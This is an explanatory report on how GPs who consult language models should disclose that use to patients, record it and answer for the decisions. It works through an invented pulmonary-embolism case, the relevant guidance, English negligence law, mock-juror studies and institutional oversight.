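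Two summaries of the College's position paper differ on what its figure of "nearly 60%" measures. Psychiatric Times gives it as the share of Americans who are uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI, and epocrates as the share who worry that AI would harm their relationships with clinicians. Both descriptions probably trace back to an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, which IT-Online reported. In that survey, 60% were uncomfortable and 57% expected worse relationships, so "nearly 60%" fits the epocrates description better.

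Discomfort stayed at 60% while comfort fell from 39% to 30%, but the fall may not reflect a real loss of comfort. The earlier answers add up to 99% and the later ones to 90%, which suggests that more people in 2026 gave no firm answer, perhaps because the question made that easier. Other polls are mixed. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that most Americans were comfortable with input from AI as long as humans kept oversight. That condition may explain much of the gap, since Pew's respondents also preferred AI with human review to AI alone. A GP who mentions the model should therefore also say, at the same time, who makes the decision.

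### Whether lower trust is a reason to stay silent

Experiments confirm that disclosing AI use can lower people's opinion of a doctor. In a 2025 study, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. People rated those doctors as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment, even if the doctor used AI only for administration. The differences were fairly small. In a 2024 study, Reis's group gave 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice lower when it was credited to a doctor working with AI than when it was credited to a doctor alone.

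Mello and colleagues cite evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than messages from doctors, then rated them lower after learning that AI was involved.

These results apply only loosely to a GP and a patient who know each other. People judging a stranger's advertisement have almost nothing else to go on, and a label doesn't explain what the doctor did with the model. Still, the penalty is probably real, and it could leave some patients worse off. In the earlier worked example, the model added 127 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If 5% of patients asked the doctor not to use it after hearing about it, there would be about six fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000.

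The loss of trust that can follow disclosure is a poor reason for doctors to say nothing about using AI. Montgomery's obstetrician similarly kept quiet because she expected patients who knew the facts to choose badly, and the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. The loss of trust is also evidence that AI use is material. If learning about it changes how people judge a doctor's advice, they attach significance to it, and a doctor who doesn't tell a patient is keeping trust that the patient might not have given had they known.

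Doctors also have a selfish reason to be open. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann studied trust in people in other jobs who had used AI. Disclosing it reduced trust in them, but being exposed by someone else reduced it more. Patients may well find out, because the notes should record a model's part in the decision and many patients can now read their notes online.

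Doctors have good reason to take care over how they tell patients that they consulted a language model. A patient who hears only "I used AI" may think the machine made the decision. It would be better for the doctor to give the medical reasons, say who is responsible, and then mention the model.

### Three versions of the invented case

Suppose first that the GP only looked up a fact, such as how long the risk of a clot stays raised after a flight, and typed nothing about the patient. This is close to looking it up in a textbook. A notice on the practice's website that its doctors use AI for reference would meet New Zealand's standard for low-risk use. The Texas law on diagnosis would probably not apply, because the model made no recommendation about her. The FSMB's wording is so broad that it might still call for a mention. The GP need not bring up the model, but should answer truthfully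 if she asks.

In the case as it happened, the GP gave the model her findings and checked the resulting list. It influenced the consultation, since the GP examined her legs again and asked another question, but the plan stayed the same. A Texan doctor would have to tell her. In England *Montgomery* probably wouldn't require it, but the BMJ's advice favours it, and on Mello's framework she should get a notice because she could have objected. The GP could have said this before typing:

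"I'd like to put your symptoms, without your name, into a program that suggests possible causes, in case I've missed one. I'll make the decision myself. Is that all right?"

This disclosure takes about 12 seconds. It mentions the model, explains its part and asks permission. Afterwards the GP can add that the program's output included a possible clot in the lung, that this is very unlikely (1%) because her pulse, oxygen and legs are normal, and that she should call for an ambulance if she faints, coughs up blood or gets sharp chest pain. That advice matters more to her than learning about the software, because if she does have a clot, she will have to notice the symptoms without the GP there.

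In the third version, the model's reply changes the plan. It includes a question about whether she takes oestrogen, which raises the risk of clots. The GP asks her again, and she remembers a contraceptive pill that she buys online and hadn't counted as a medicine. She no longer meets all eight of Kline's criteria. The GP raises the estimate from 1% to 4%, above the 1.8% threshold for testing, and recommends a D-dimer.

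She needs to know the likely results to decide whether to have the test. Of 1,000 patients with a 4% chance of a clot, about 518 would test positive and 38 of those would have one. So she has roughly an even chance of needing a scan, and a 7% chance of having a clot if she needs one. The GP should also tell her that the program prompted the question about the pill. This shouldn't frighten her, because the pill is the reason for the test and the GP can defend it without the model. If the GP couldn't give any reason beyond the model's answer, the patient would need to know that too.

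New Zealand's rule would now require informed consent, since the model played a significant role in the diagnosis. But the GP couldn't have known that before consulting it. Any rule that makes consent depend on the model's influence has this problem. To comply, doctors in New Zealand will have to ask patients before every query that might influence the diagnosis, which is nearly all diagnostic queries. A short question like the one above makes that manageable, and there is a good case for British GPs to do the same, although no rule requires it.

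### When the patient says no

If the patient refuses, the GP should not use the model for her, even without identifying details. Leaving them out may protect her privacy, but she refused the model itself, and a doctor who asks permission and then uses it anyway has deceived her.

New Zealand's guidance requires the doctor to explain how refusing the model will affect the patient's care. In this case, the GP can truthfully say only that the program sometimes suggests a cause the GP has missed, that it is sometimes wrong, and that no trial has shown that it makes patients healthier. If the patient refuses, the GP can use the Wells score, consult a guideline or phone a colleague. The GP must still consider a clot and can't shorten the examination because the patient refused.

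Sometimes a doctor can't reasonably avoid using AI when a patient refuses it. The BMJ advises doctors to look for an alternative and, if there isn't one, to explain the situation to the patient. If a hospital's scanner has AI built in, for example, the patient may have to choose between that scan, no scan, or a different hospital. The BMJ also warns that doctors may face criticism for not using AI when they should have. A doctor who respects an informed refusal has a good defence, because adults with the capacity to decide may refuse even life-saving treatment. But that defence depends on the patient having understood what she was giving up, and explaining this takes more than a sentence when the tool has strong evidence behind it, as AI in breast screening does.

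A patient may also object after the GP has consulted the model, if the GP didn't mention it beforehand. The GP can apologise, agree not to use the model for her again and ask the practice whether it can delete the query. But the GP can't forget the answer and shouldn't pretend to. If the model's answer included a clot and the GP now thinks one is possible, the GP still needs to tell the patient, who can accept or refuse a test for it as she could any other test.

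## Recording the consultation and answering for the decision

The GP in the invented case has decided against a D-dimer test, although the model listed a clot in the lung second, and the patient has gone home. If she does have a clot, a colleague, a regulator or a judge may later ask why the GP didn't test for it. By then the GP will have seen hundreds of other patients, so the answer will depend largely on the notes.

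### What to write down

Doctors write notes mainly for whoever treats the patient next. As Berz points out, notes also support informed decisions, meet legal and professional requirements, and serve as evidence in court. Poor notes can lead to professional discipline even without a lawsuit. According to the FSMB, inadequate records were the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions by American state medical boards from 2015 to 2019.

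Colleagues reading the GP's notes need to know that "pulmonary embolism" came from a model's list and not from the GP's examination. In this patient's record, "possible asthma" had already become "known asthma" as doctors copied it from note to note. "Possible clot" could become "previous clot" in the same way, which would wrongly add 1.5 points to her later Wells scores.

The model's version and the exact query matter too, because makers replace their models often and a small change in wording can change the answer. The fullest advice on what to record is in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2025 guide from Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors facing complaints and claims. The BMJ's rules, as summarised by Бахарев, are shorter, and the law firm Clyde & Co has its own list for doctors who use chatbots.

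| Source | What to record | When to record reasons |
|---|---|---|
| FSMB | How the doctor used, or will use, the model's answer | When departing from the advice; a doctor who follows it should have a reason ready |
| Medical Council of New Zealand | Any use of AI that influenced a decision, and whether the patient consented where consent was necessary | When the use is unusual, or when the doctor doesn't follow a recommendation and this has significant implications |
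| BMJ | Where and how the doctor used AI, and the name and details of the system | No specific rule |
| Medical Protection | Name and version, time and purpose, comparison with the patient's findings, the discussion with the patient, steps taken to keep the patient safe | Always |
| Clyde & Co | Why the doctor chose the tool, what the prompt was, how the answer applied to this patient | When agreeing with the answer |

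### Two rules about reasons

FSMB expects doctors to have a reason for following or rejecting a model's advice. Following the advice without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the advice should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient comes to harm. Once a tool has produced an answer, the doctor cannot ignore it and must record in the notes what they did with it.

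This rule works better for a model that recommends one treatment than for one that lists possible diagnoses. A list with a clot in second place doesn't recommend a D-dimer test, so it is unclear whether the GP who orders only a breathing test and a blood count has followed the advice or departed from it. FSMB also says that the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice would fall below the standard of care. Read literally, that is too strict, because doctors often have two acceptable options. A colleague who ordered the D-dimer for this patient might not have been negligent either.

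The FSMB expects from doctors "a reasonable interpretation" of how an opaque system reached its answer, but doesn't expect them to trace its steps. A language model's stated reason may not be the real one, so an honest doctor would record it only as the reason the model gave. In the invented case, the model still ranked a clot second after the GP removed the flight from the query, so a note saying the flight was the reason for that ranking would probably have been false.

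The Medical Council of New Zealand asks for less. It says doctors should note when AI influenced a decision, but need to explain a disagreement with it only if the disagreement has significant implications for the patient's care. A GP who dismisses a blood clot from the model's list should therefore write a sentence or two explaining why, but needn't do so for bronchitis. This saves time, but the doctor has to judge significance before knowing the outcome, while others will judge it afterwards. The sensible test is how much the condition could harm the patient if the doctor were wrong to dismiss it.

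### The entry for the invented patient

The GP's entry might read as follows. The patient, the tool and its version number are all invented.

> She has been breathless on exertion for 3 weeks, with some wheeze in the evenings. She has no cough, fever or chest pain, including on breathing in. Her pulse is 94, her oxygen is 97%, her chest is clear, and her legs are not swollen or tender (I examined them twice). She took a nine-hour flight 5 weeks ago. She has had no earlier clot, cancer or recent surgery, and takes no oestrogen or other medicines. Her record lists asthma, but no breathing test has confirmed it, so I have corrected the entry. Before using AI, I thought asthma was most likely and put the chance of a clot in the lung at about 1%. With her agreement, I used the practice AI assistant, version 3.1, to look for causes I had missed. I left out her name and date of birth, and saved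 the query and answers. It listed asthma first and a clot second, citing the flight, and still listed a clot second when I removed the flight. I did not order a D-dimer because she meets all eight of Kline's criteria, so testing is more likely to harm than help, and the AI raised no finding I hadn't considered. I ordered a blood count and a breathing test. I told her that a clot is very unlikely, and to call an ambulance if she faints, coughs up blood or gets sharp chest pain. I will review her in one week.

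About 70 words of this concern the model. Typing them takes nearly two minutes, so a GP who consulted a model about ten patients a day would spend more than a quarter of an hour on such notes. That is a good reason to prefer a tool that automatically saves each query and answer in the record. When the answer adds nothing and no dangerous diagnosis is in question, one line is enough.

The reason for not testing is based on the patient's findings, so it would be just as good if the GP had never opened the tool. The GP also recorded an estimate made before consulting the tool. A GP who didn't make one shouldn't add one afterwards, because inventing reasoning is worse than leaving it out.

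### Why regulators hold the doctor responsible

A patient who thinks a doctor made a serious mistake can complain to the regulator, sue for damages, or both. The regulator decides whether the doctor is fit to practise. It can warn, restrict, suspend or strike off a doctor even if nobody came to harm, but it pays the patient nothing. A civil court can compensate the patient, but only for harm the doctor's carelessness caused, and it has no power over the licence. The FSMB regards failure to apply human judgement to an AI output as a violation of professional duty, so a doctor who copies a model's treatment plan into the record unread could face discipline even if the plan was right and the patient had no grounds to sue.

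The doctor is held responsible partly because of jurisdiction. State medical boards license doctors and don't regulate tools, as the FSMB explains, so the doctor is the only party they can discipline. The Medical Council of New Zealand similarly notes that registration belongs to an individual and cannot pass to an AI system.

A better justification is that the doctor is usually the last person who can stop a wrong answer from reaching the patient. The GP can feel the patient's legs, ask again about medicines, and decide to do nothing. FSMB also wants boards to apply more scrutiny as a tool's function comes closer to practising medicine, so a tool that produces a differential diagnosis would get much more scrutiny than one that schedules appointments.

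Doctors' defence organisations think this can be unfair. Medical Protection warns that a doctor who follows a bad recommendation may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, despite having little control over the system and perhaps little understanding of how it works. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes the warning and agrees that doctors face tools they lack the time and knowledge to assess. The complaint is strong for a hospital doctor whose employer installed the tool, but much weaker for a GP who chose to use a chatbot on their own phone.

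### What "ultimately responsible" means in court

The FSMB advises licensing boards that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. A negligence claim still requires fault, so this advice does not make a doctor liable for every mistake a model makes, although its literal wording would.

In court, the phrase mainly means that a doctor can't escape liability by blaming the model. English law gives AI no legal personality, so a patient can't sue it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, adds that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as an employer is for an employee. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI to a child, whose limited independence usually doesn't break the chain of causation between an adult's carelessness and the harm. By the same reasoning, a GP who carelessly acted on a model's answer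 could hardly argue that the model alone caused the harm. A hospital or a developer may owe duties too, so the doctor isn't necessarily the only possible defendant.

The comparison comes from the Taskforce's Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), which covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Statement doesn't bind judges, but according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the Taskforce says that English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The Taskforce sees no need for new legislation on AI.

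### Duty and breach

Suppose the invented patient collapses with a large clot in her lung ten days after the appointment. She survives with lasting damage and sues the GP. She must prove that the GP owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the damage.

The GP clearly owed her a duty of care because she was the GP's patient. Most of the argument would be about breach. Under *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, the GP would need the support of a responsible body of doctors whose view withstands logical analysis. The Taskforce, as quoted by Clyde & Co, says that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", so the court would hear from expert GPs.

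The Taskforce also lists ways in which a professional can be careless with AI. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), these include failing to investigate a system before using it, to understand its limits, to be open with clients, to protect confidential information, to make sure of adequate testing and to maintain human oversight. Most of the Taskforce's examples concern lawyers, but a GP can apply them without much trouble:

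- **Understanding.** Professionals must be able to explain, at least in broad terms, how the AI works. The GP who told the patient that the program suggests possible causes, and that the GP makes the decision, has made a fair start. The GP should also know that the program can invent things and that its answers vary.
- **Oversight.** A professional who doesn't oversee a system's outputs will probably be negligent, and oversight may include looking for errors and bias. The GP checked the list against the patient's findings and ran the query again without the flight.
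- **Openness.** Telling a client about AI doesn't excuse careless use of it, as Mandagere notes. The patient's agreement to the query therefore doesn't help the GP on any other point.

According to the BMJ's experts, as summarised by Бахарев, doctors may already face criticism on five grounds, which concern similar issues from the clinic's perspective.

| Ground for criticism | How it could arise with a breathless patient | What the notes could show |
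|---|---|---|
| Using an unsuitable system | The GP asks a tool that the practice approved only for writing up consultations | The tool's name and version |
| Using a suitable system badly | The GP types "probably her asthma, do you agree?" | The saved query |
| Not using a system when the doctor should have | The GP leaves a proven tool switched off | Why the GP did without it |
| Not giving the patient material information | The GP recommends a scan only because a model listed a clot, and doesn't say so | What the GP told her |
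| Using a system when the doctor should not have | The patient has refused it | Her answer when the GP asked |

In the invented case, the GP would probably win on breach. The patient met all eight of Kline's criteria, and the NICE guideline suggests considering them when a doctor already thinks a clot unlikely. According to Berz, following such a guideline is ordinarily strong evidence of reasonable practice. The patient's lawyers would argue that the GP dismissed the model's suggestion of a clot, but the GP's tool doesn't clearly meet Berz's conditions for a duty to follow its advice.

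The GP would be in a much weaker position if the model had left a clot off its list and the GP had therefore never asked about the flight or looked at her legs. No responsible body of GPs would support skipping those steps because a chatbot didn't mention them. Berz adds that it could be negligent to rely on a tool known to give inconsistent answers, or one that nobody has validated for the patient's group. The first concern applies to any language model whose answers vary between attempts.

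A GP also couldn't defend the claim by calling the model's particular mistake unforeseeable, because only the kind of error has to be foreseeable, and chatbots are known to miss diagnoses. Yet a foreseeable risk doesn't always make an activity careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball flew out of its ground and hit a woman in the road, because this happened so rarely. Berz suggests that courts could treat a useful AI system with reasonable safeguards in the same way.

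### Causation and proof

Suppose instead that the court finds the GP should have ordered a D-dimer. The patient must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the test would have spared her the damage. If the clot was already there at the appointment, this is fairly easy, since the test would very probably have detected it and treatment works well. If the clot formed in the ten days after the appointment, a test that day would have found nothing, and her claim fails.

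The link is harder to prove if the GP's only fault was not reading past the first line of the model's answer. That would be careless, and a regulator might investigate. But the patient would have to show that a GP who had read the whole answer would have acted differently, and a careful GP might still not have tested someone who met all eight criteria.

Courts will sometimes need to know what a model would have answered. The Taskforce expects experts to answer some of these questions by running prompts and varying the scenario, as Mills & Reeve explain. An expert could put the GP's query to the same version of the model 100 times. If 90 of the answers mentioned a clot, a court could reasonably find that the GP would have seen it mentioned. The experiment is impossible if nobody saved the query, and unreliable if the maker has withdrawn that version.

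Where such evidence is missing, English courts can consider whose fault that is. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ferry company had not made the noise assessments the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence about noise favourably and the company's sceptically. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests similar treatment where a professional should have recorded a decision about the reliability of an AI output but didn't.

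Berz sets out the limits of this principle. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the defendant couldn't produce a call log but had no duty to preserve it, so the judge refused to hold its absence against him. A patient would therefore need to show that the doctor had a duty to keep the missing record, and that this duty was meant to protect against this kind of problem. Professional rules about recording AI use help to establish such a duty, so they matter in court even if the regulator never acts on them.

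The General Medical Council requires clear and accurate notes, and a query that influenced a diagnosis arguably belongs in them, though the GMC has no separate record-keeping rule for AI. The practice also needs to keep its AI logs long enough to respond to a claim. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but a patient in England usually has three years to start a claim.

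The Taskforce thinks courts might relax the test for causation if the black-box nature of AI makes proof scientifically impossible. Courts relaxed it in *Fairchild* (2002) for workers with an asbestos cancer who couldn't show which employer's dust had caused it, accepting proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. Berz is more doubtful, since the Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that *Fairchild* is a narrow exception. The exception would rarely help a patient in a case like this one, where ordinary medical evidence can show whether she had a clot.

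The warning about when to call an ambulance can also protect the GP legally. If a patient ignores clear advice, a court may reduce the damages for contributory negligence. Mills & Reeve says this partial defence should remain available for harm involving AI. To rely on it, the GP would have to prove that the patient received the advice.

### Careful reliance on wrong advice

A doctor can use a model carefully and still act on a wrong answer. Suppose the GP checks a suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings, opens the cited guideline, and orders the test that should settle the question, and all three support a diagnosis that is wrong. Clyde & Co expect the doctor to argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so there was no breach and the claim fails. The patient would then have to consider a claim against those who developed or supplied the tool.

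This is how the law already treats a doctor who acts on a faulty laboratory report. But relying on a laboratory is easier to justify than relying on a language model, because laboratories measure how often their tests are wrong and doctors have relied on them for generations. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* explains that an English court would apply *Bolam* and *Bolitho* to the decision to rely on the AI. No settled body of opinion on chatbots exists yet, so for now the defence is likely to succeed only where the patient's own findings supported the model's answer. In Berz's view, such support also makes it reasonable to follow unexplained advice.

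### How few cases there are

No court in England or the United States appears to have decided a negligence claim against a doctor over a language model's advice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, wrote in his foreword to the Legal Statement that "few cases have yet reached the courts" on AI harm of any kind. Phillips concludes that doctors can't yet know what standard of care courts will expect of them. American claims won't clarify that standard quickly, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, and the rest take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

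A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 concerns the same disease as the invented case. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care for worsening symptoms, weeks before a clot in the lung nearly killed him. The suit is the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Winters also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Because no doctor is a defendant, the ruling won't settle what a doctor who consults ChatGPT owes a patient.

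### What mock jurors think

American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent after hearing experts from both sides. Because there are few real verdicts, researchers have asked volunteers to read about an invented lawsuit and act as jurors.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in NEJM AI in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) summarises it. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. These are results for the brain bleed:

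| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | nearly 75% |

On a jury of twelve, the difference between 56% and 75% is about two more jurors siding with the patient. The participants did not debate the case with other jurors or hear experts argue about it, and they knew from the start that the AI had been right. A real jury would know that too, because patients sue when something has gone wrong.

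The order of work also affected participants' judgments in a later study by the same group, which Penn State describes. All 282 participants read that an AI had flagged a brain scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 30 points. It is also unknown whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

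This finding conflicts with the evidence on accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model gave its assessment first. If both results hold up in practice, the routine that looks most careful to a jury may not be the best one for patients. But the two studies used very different tasks, and a GP can easily satisfy jurors by noting a first impression and then giving the model only the clinical findings.

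The other line of research is about treatment. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because court-appointed experts have the most influence in Germany. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

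| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In all three groups, the same dose received a higher average rating when the AI had recommended it, though two of the gaps in the German groups could be due to chance. Among American adults, the AI's recommendation raised the average rating by 0.42 points whether the dose was standard or unusual. A doctor who gives an unusual treatment therefore gets some protection if an AI recommended it, whereas legal scholars had predicted that following unusual AI advice would increase liability.

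The effect is modest. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to find even the least popular decision reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues used a single story about a drug dose, in which the AI was the hospital's routine tool. They excluded almost half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. Judges in England decide negligence claims without a jury, so the German doctors' ratings are probably the better guide to how expert witnesses there might react.

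### Whether the rules push doctors to agree

If doctors have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing with the model becomes the easy choice. This problem is clearest in New Zealand's rule, but FSMB's rule also favors agreement, since it calls for a written reason when a doctor departs from advice, and FSMB generally expects that reason to be that the advice was substandard. The juror experiments suggest that doctors who fear disagreeing face a real risk. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe and that patients suffer anxiety and needless follow-up as a result. For clots, the effect on patients could be large, since a model that often raises false alarms could send about a quarter of them for scans, as in the earlier example.

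Agreement has legal risks too. In the passage that Phillips quotes, Medical Protection says doctors can face a claim for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. Rejecting the model's advice looks riskier to the doctor, though, because if the advice was right, the record shows that the doctor was warned. A doctor who follows bad advice can at least point out that the tool made the same mistake.

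It is reasonable to ask doctors to record more when they set aside a warning about a dangerous disease, because the patient could die if they are wrong. This applies whether or not the warning came from a machine. If a colleague had suggested a clot, or the patient had worried about one herself, the GP should also have written down why it was unlikely. A fairer rule would require a written reason whenever a doctor sets aside a serious diagnosis, whoever or whatever raised it.

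The same rule should cover a doctor who replaces their own diagnosis with the model's. In Chanda's study, physicians did this in about a third of the cases where they had been right and the model wrong. Yet a doctor in New Zealand who switched would normally have to record only that AI influenced the decision. A short note of the original diagnosis and the finding that changed the doctor's mind would be enough. A doctor who can't name such a finding should look again before changing the diagnosis.

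Leaving the model out of the notes is a poor way for doctors to protect themselves, because an approved tool keeps its own logs, a court may hold the missing explanation against them, and a regulator may treat deliberate concealment as dishonesty.

Evidence about the model's errors would protect a dissenting doctor better. Bernstein told Brown University that people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know that it isn't perfect. It would help the GP to show what share of the model's clot suggestions are false alarms. In the earlier calculation, that share was more than nine in ten even at the lowest false-alarm rate. A practice that had audited its tool on old records could give a court a rough estimate.

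## What hospitals and developers owe

The rules for individual doctors all rely on the doctor to catch a language model's mistakes, but in experiments, doctors miss many of them. The "clinician in the loop" rule, which requires a clinician to review an AI output before it affects a patient, therefore protects patients less than it seems to. It also makes the GP in the invented case accountable for a tool that the GP didn't build and can't properly test.

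### The doctor as the last safeguard

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., BMJ, 2026) describes an endocrinologist (a specialist in hormone diseases) who examines a patient's thyroid gland by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the lump as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts this, the patient may go through needless and harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to reassure the patient, justify not doing a biopsy and document it all. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer has gone untreated and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay. Nobody at the company that made the tool faces a comparable choice.

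The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues trace this idea to engineering. They object that it makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of complex systems' safety, because it assumes they can reliably find the systems' errors while also looking after patients. The recommendation also covers very different products: regulators treat diagnostic software for radiology as a medical device, but general-purpose language models in primary care are often unregulated. Review is therefore one of several safeguards for a radiologist, but nearly the only one for a GP using a chatbot on their phone.

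The assumption that clinicians will catch a model's errors looks weak. Physicians in Chanda's study often gave way to wrong answers, even though they knew they were taking part in a study. Clinicians in ordinary practice make hundreds of decisions a day and mostly lack the statistical training to judge a model, as *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* points out. HIFA's *The Lancet: Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure and automation bias reduce review to cursory approval that is "symbolic rather than substantive".

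Other critics doubt the rule for the opposite reason. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that models alone can beat doctors who use them on complex reasoning tasks, though these tasks are only part of medicine. On this view, a reviewing doctor sometimes makes the answer worse by rejecting good advice, as many of the Kenyan clinical officers did.

The rule also affects who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A contract can put a doctor in that position. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama lawsuit over a death because its licence left final medical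 decisions to doctors.

American device law also makes the doctor's role a reason for the regulator not to check some software. Since 2016, it has exempted certain decision-support software from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice.

### Why the doctor still has to answer

The best defence of the rule is that, of everyone involved, only the GP has met the patient. A developer could test its model on a million cases without learning that "known asthmatic" was a copied error in this patient's record. The patient can also ask the GP for reasons and hold the GP to account, which is much harder with a software company in another country.

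Spreading responsibility can also leave the patient with nobody to hold to account, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The GP can point out that the practice approved the tool, the practice can point to the tool's CE mark, and the maker can point to its terms, which left the decision to the GP.

These are good reasons for the GP to answer for the decision about this patient, but not to guarantee the tool's error rate, which the GP can neither measure nor change. Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works, and that they are badly prepared to carry it.

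English law also reduces the risk that dividing responsibility among many parties will leave none of them answerable. If the carelessness of several parties caused the same injury, the patient can claim full damages from any one of them, who can then recover a share from the others. Adding duties for hospitals and developers therefore gives the patient more parties to sue. The risk is greater in the many American states where each defendant may have to pay only its own share.

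### What an institution can do that a doctor can't

Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a doctor needs for their review to be a real safeguard: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Doctors can get some of these themselves, but most depend on the hospital or practice.

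Hospitals and practices have to learn how accurate a tool is largely by testing it on local patients. Suppose a group of practices runs the past records of 10,000 breathless patients through its tool, and 1% of them, or 100 patients, had a clot. If the tool names a clot in 80 of those 100, its true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. A single GP who tested the tool on 1,000 patients would have only ten with clots, and naming eight of those is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

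Price's point about people in the loop suggests that a hospital should also test how well its own doctors do with the tool, since their results may be better or worse than the tool's. Airports test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. In training sessions, a hospital could similarly give doctors old cases with known diagnoses and some deliberately wrong advice, then count the errors they catch to measure how well they work as a safeguard. It should not plant wrong advice in the cases of patients awaiting treatment.

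Institutions are also responsible for training staff. NHS Resolution advises that staff should learn a tool's purpose, the data it uses, its limitations and what to tell patients. Under FSMB's 2024 policy, a hospital that chooses a tool should educate its physicians, share reports on the tool's performance and review it regularly, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Training alone won't make doctors' checks of a tool's output reliable, as the trials with planted errors showed.

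Checking a language model's answer takes time, and a GP can't add time to a ten-minute appointment. A practice that buys a tool to fit in more patients reduces the time available for this safeguard. Eleven American groups warned in a letter organised by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, that staff in busy settings often face pressure to approve AI recommendations quickly.

A GP can ignore a bad answer but usually can't switch the tool off for everyone else. The EU's AI Act requires healthcare facilities to name qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and to give them the authority and technical means to adapt or deactivate it, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for such facilities.

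Institutions can also detect changes that a single doctor would miss. Models and patient populations change, so a tool that worked well in January may do worse by June, which engineers call drift. Suppose a tool suggests a clot in 10% of queries about breathless patients, and an update raises that to 15%. A group of practices with 1,000 such queries a month would see the count rise from about 100 to 150, far more than chance would produce. A GP with 20 queries a month would see a rise from two to three, which could easily be chance. NHS Resolution advises organisations to decide in advance which measures to watch and what level should trigger action, and to give staff a way to report problems.

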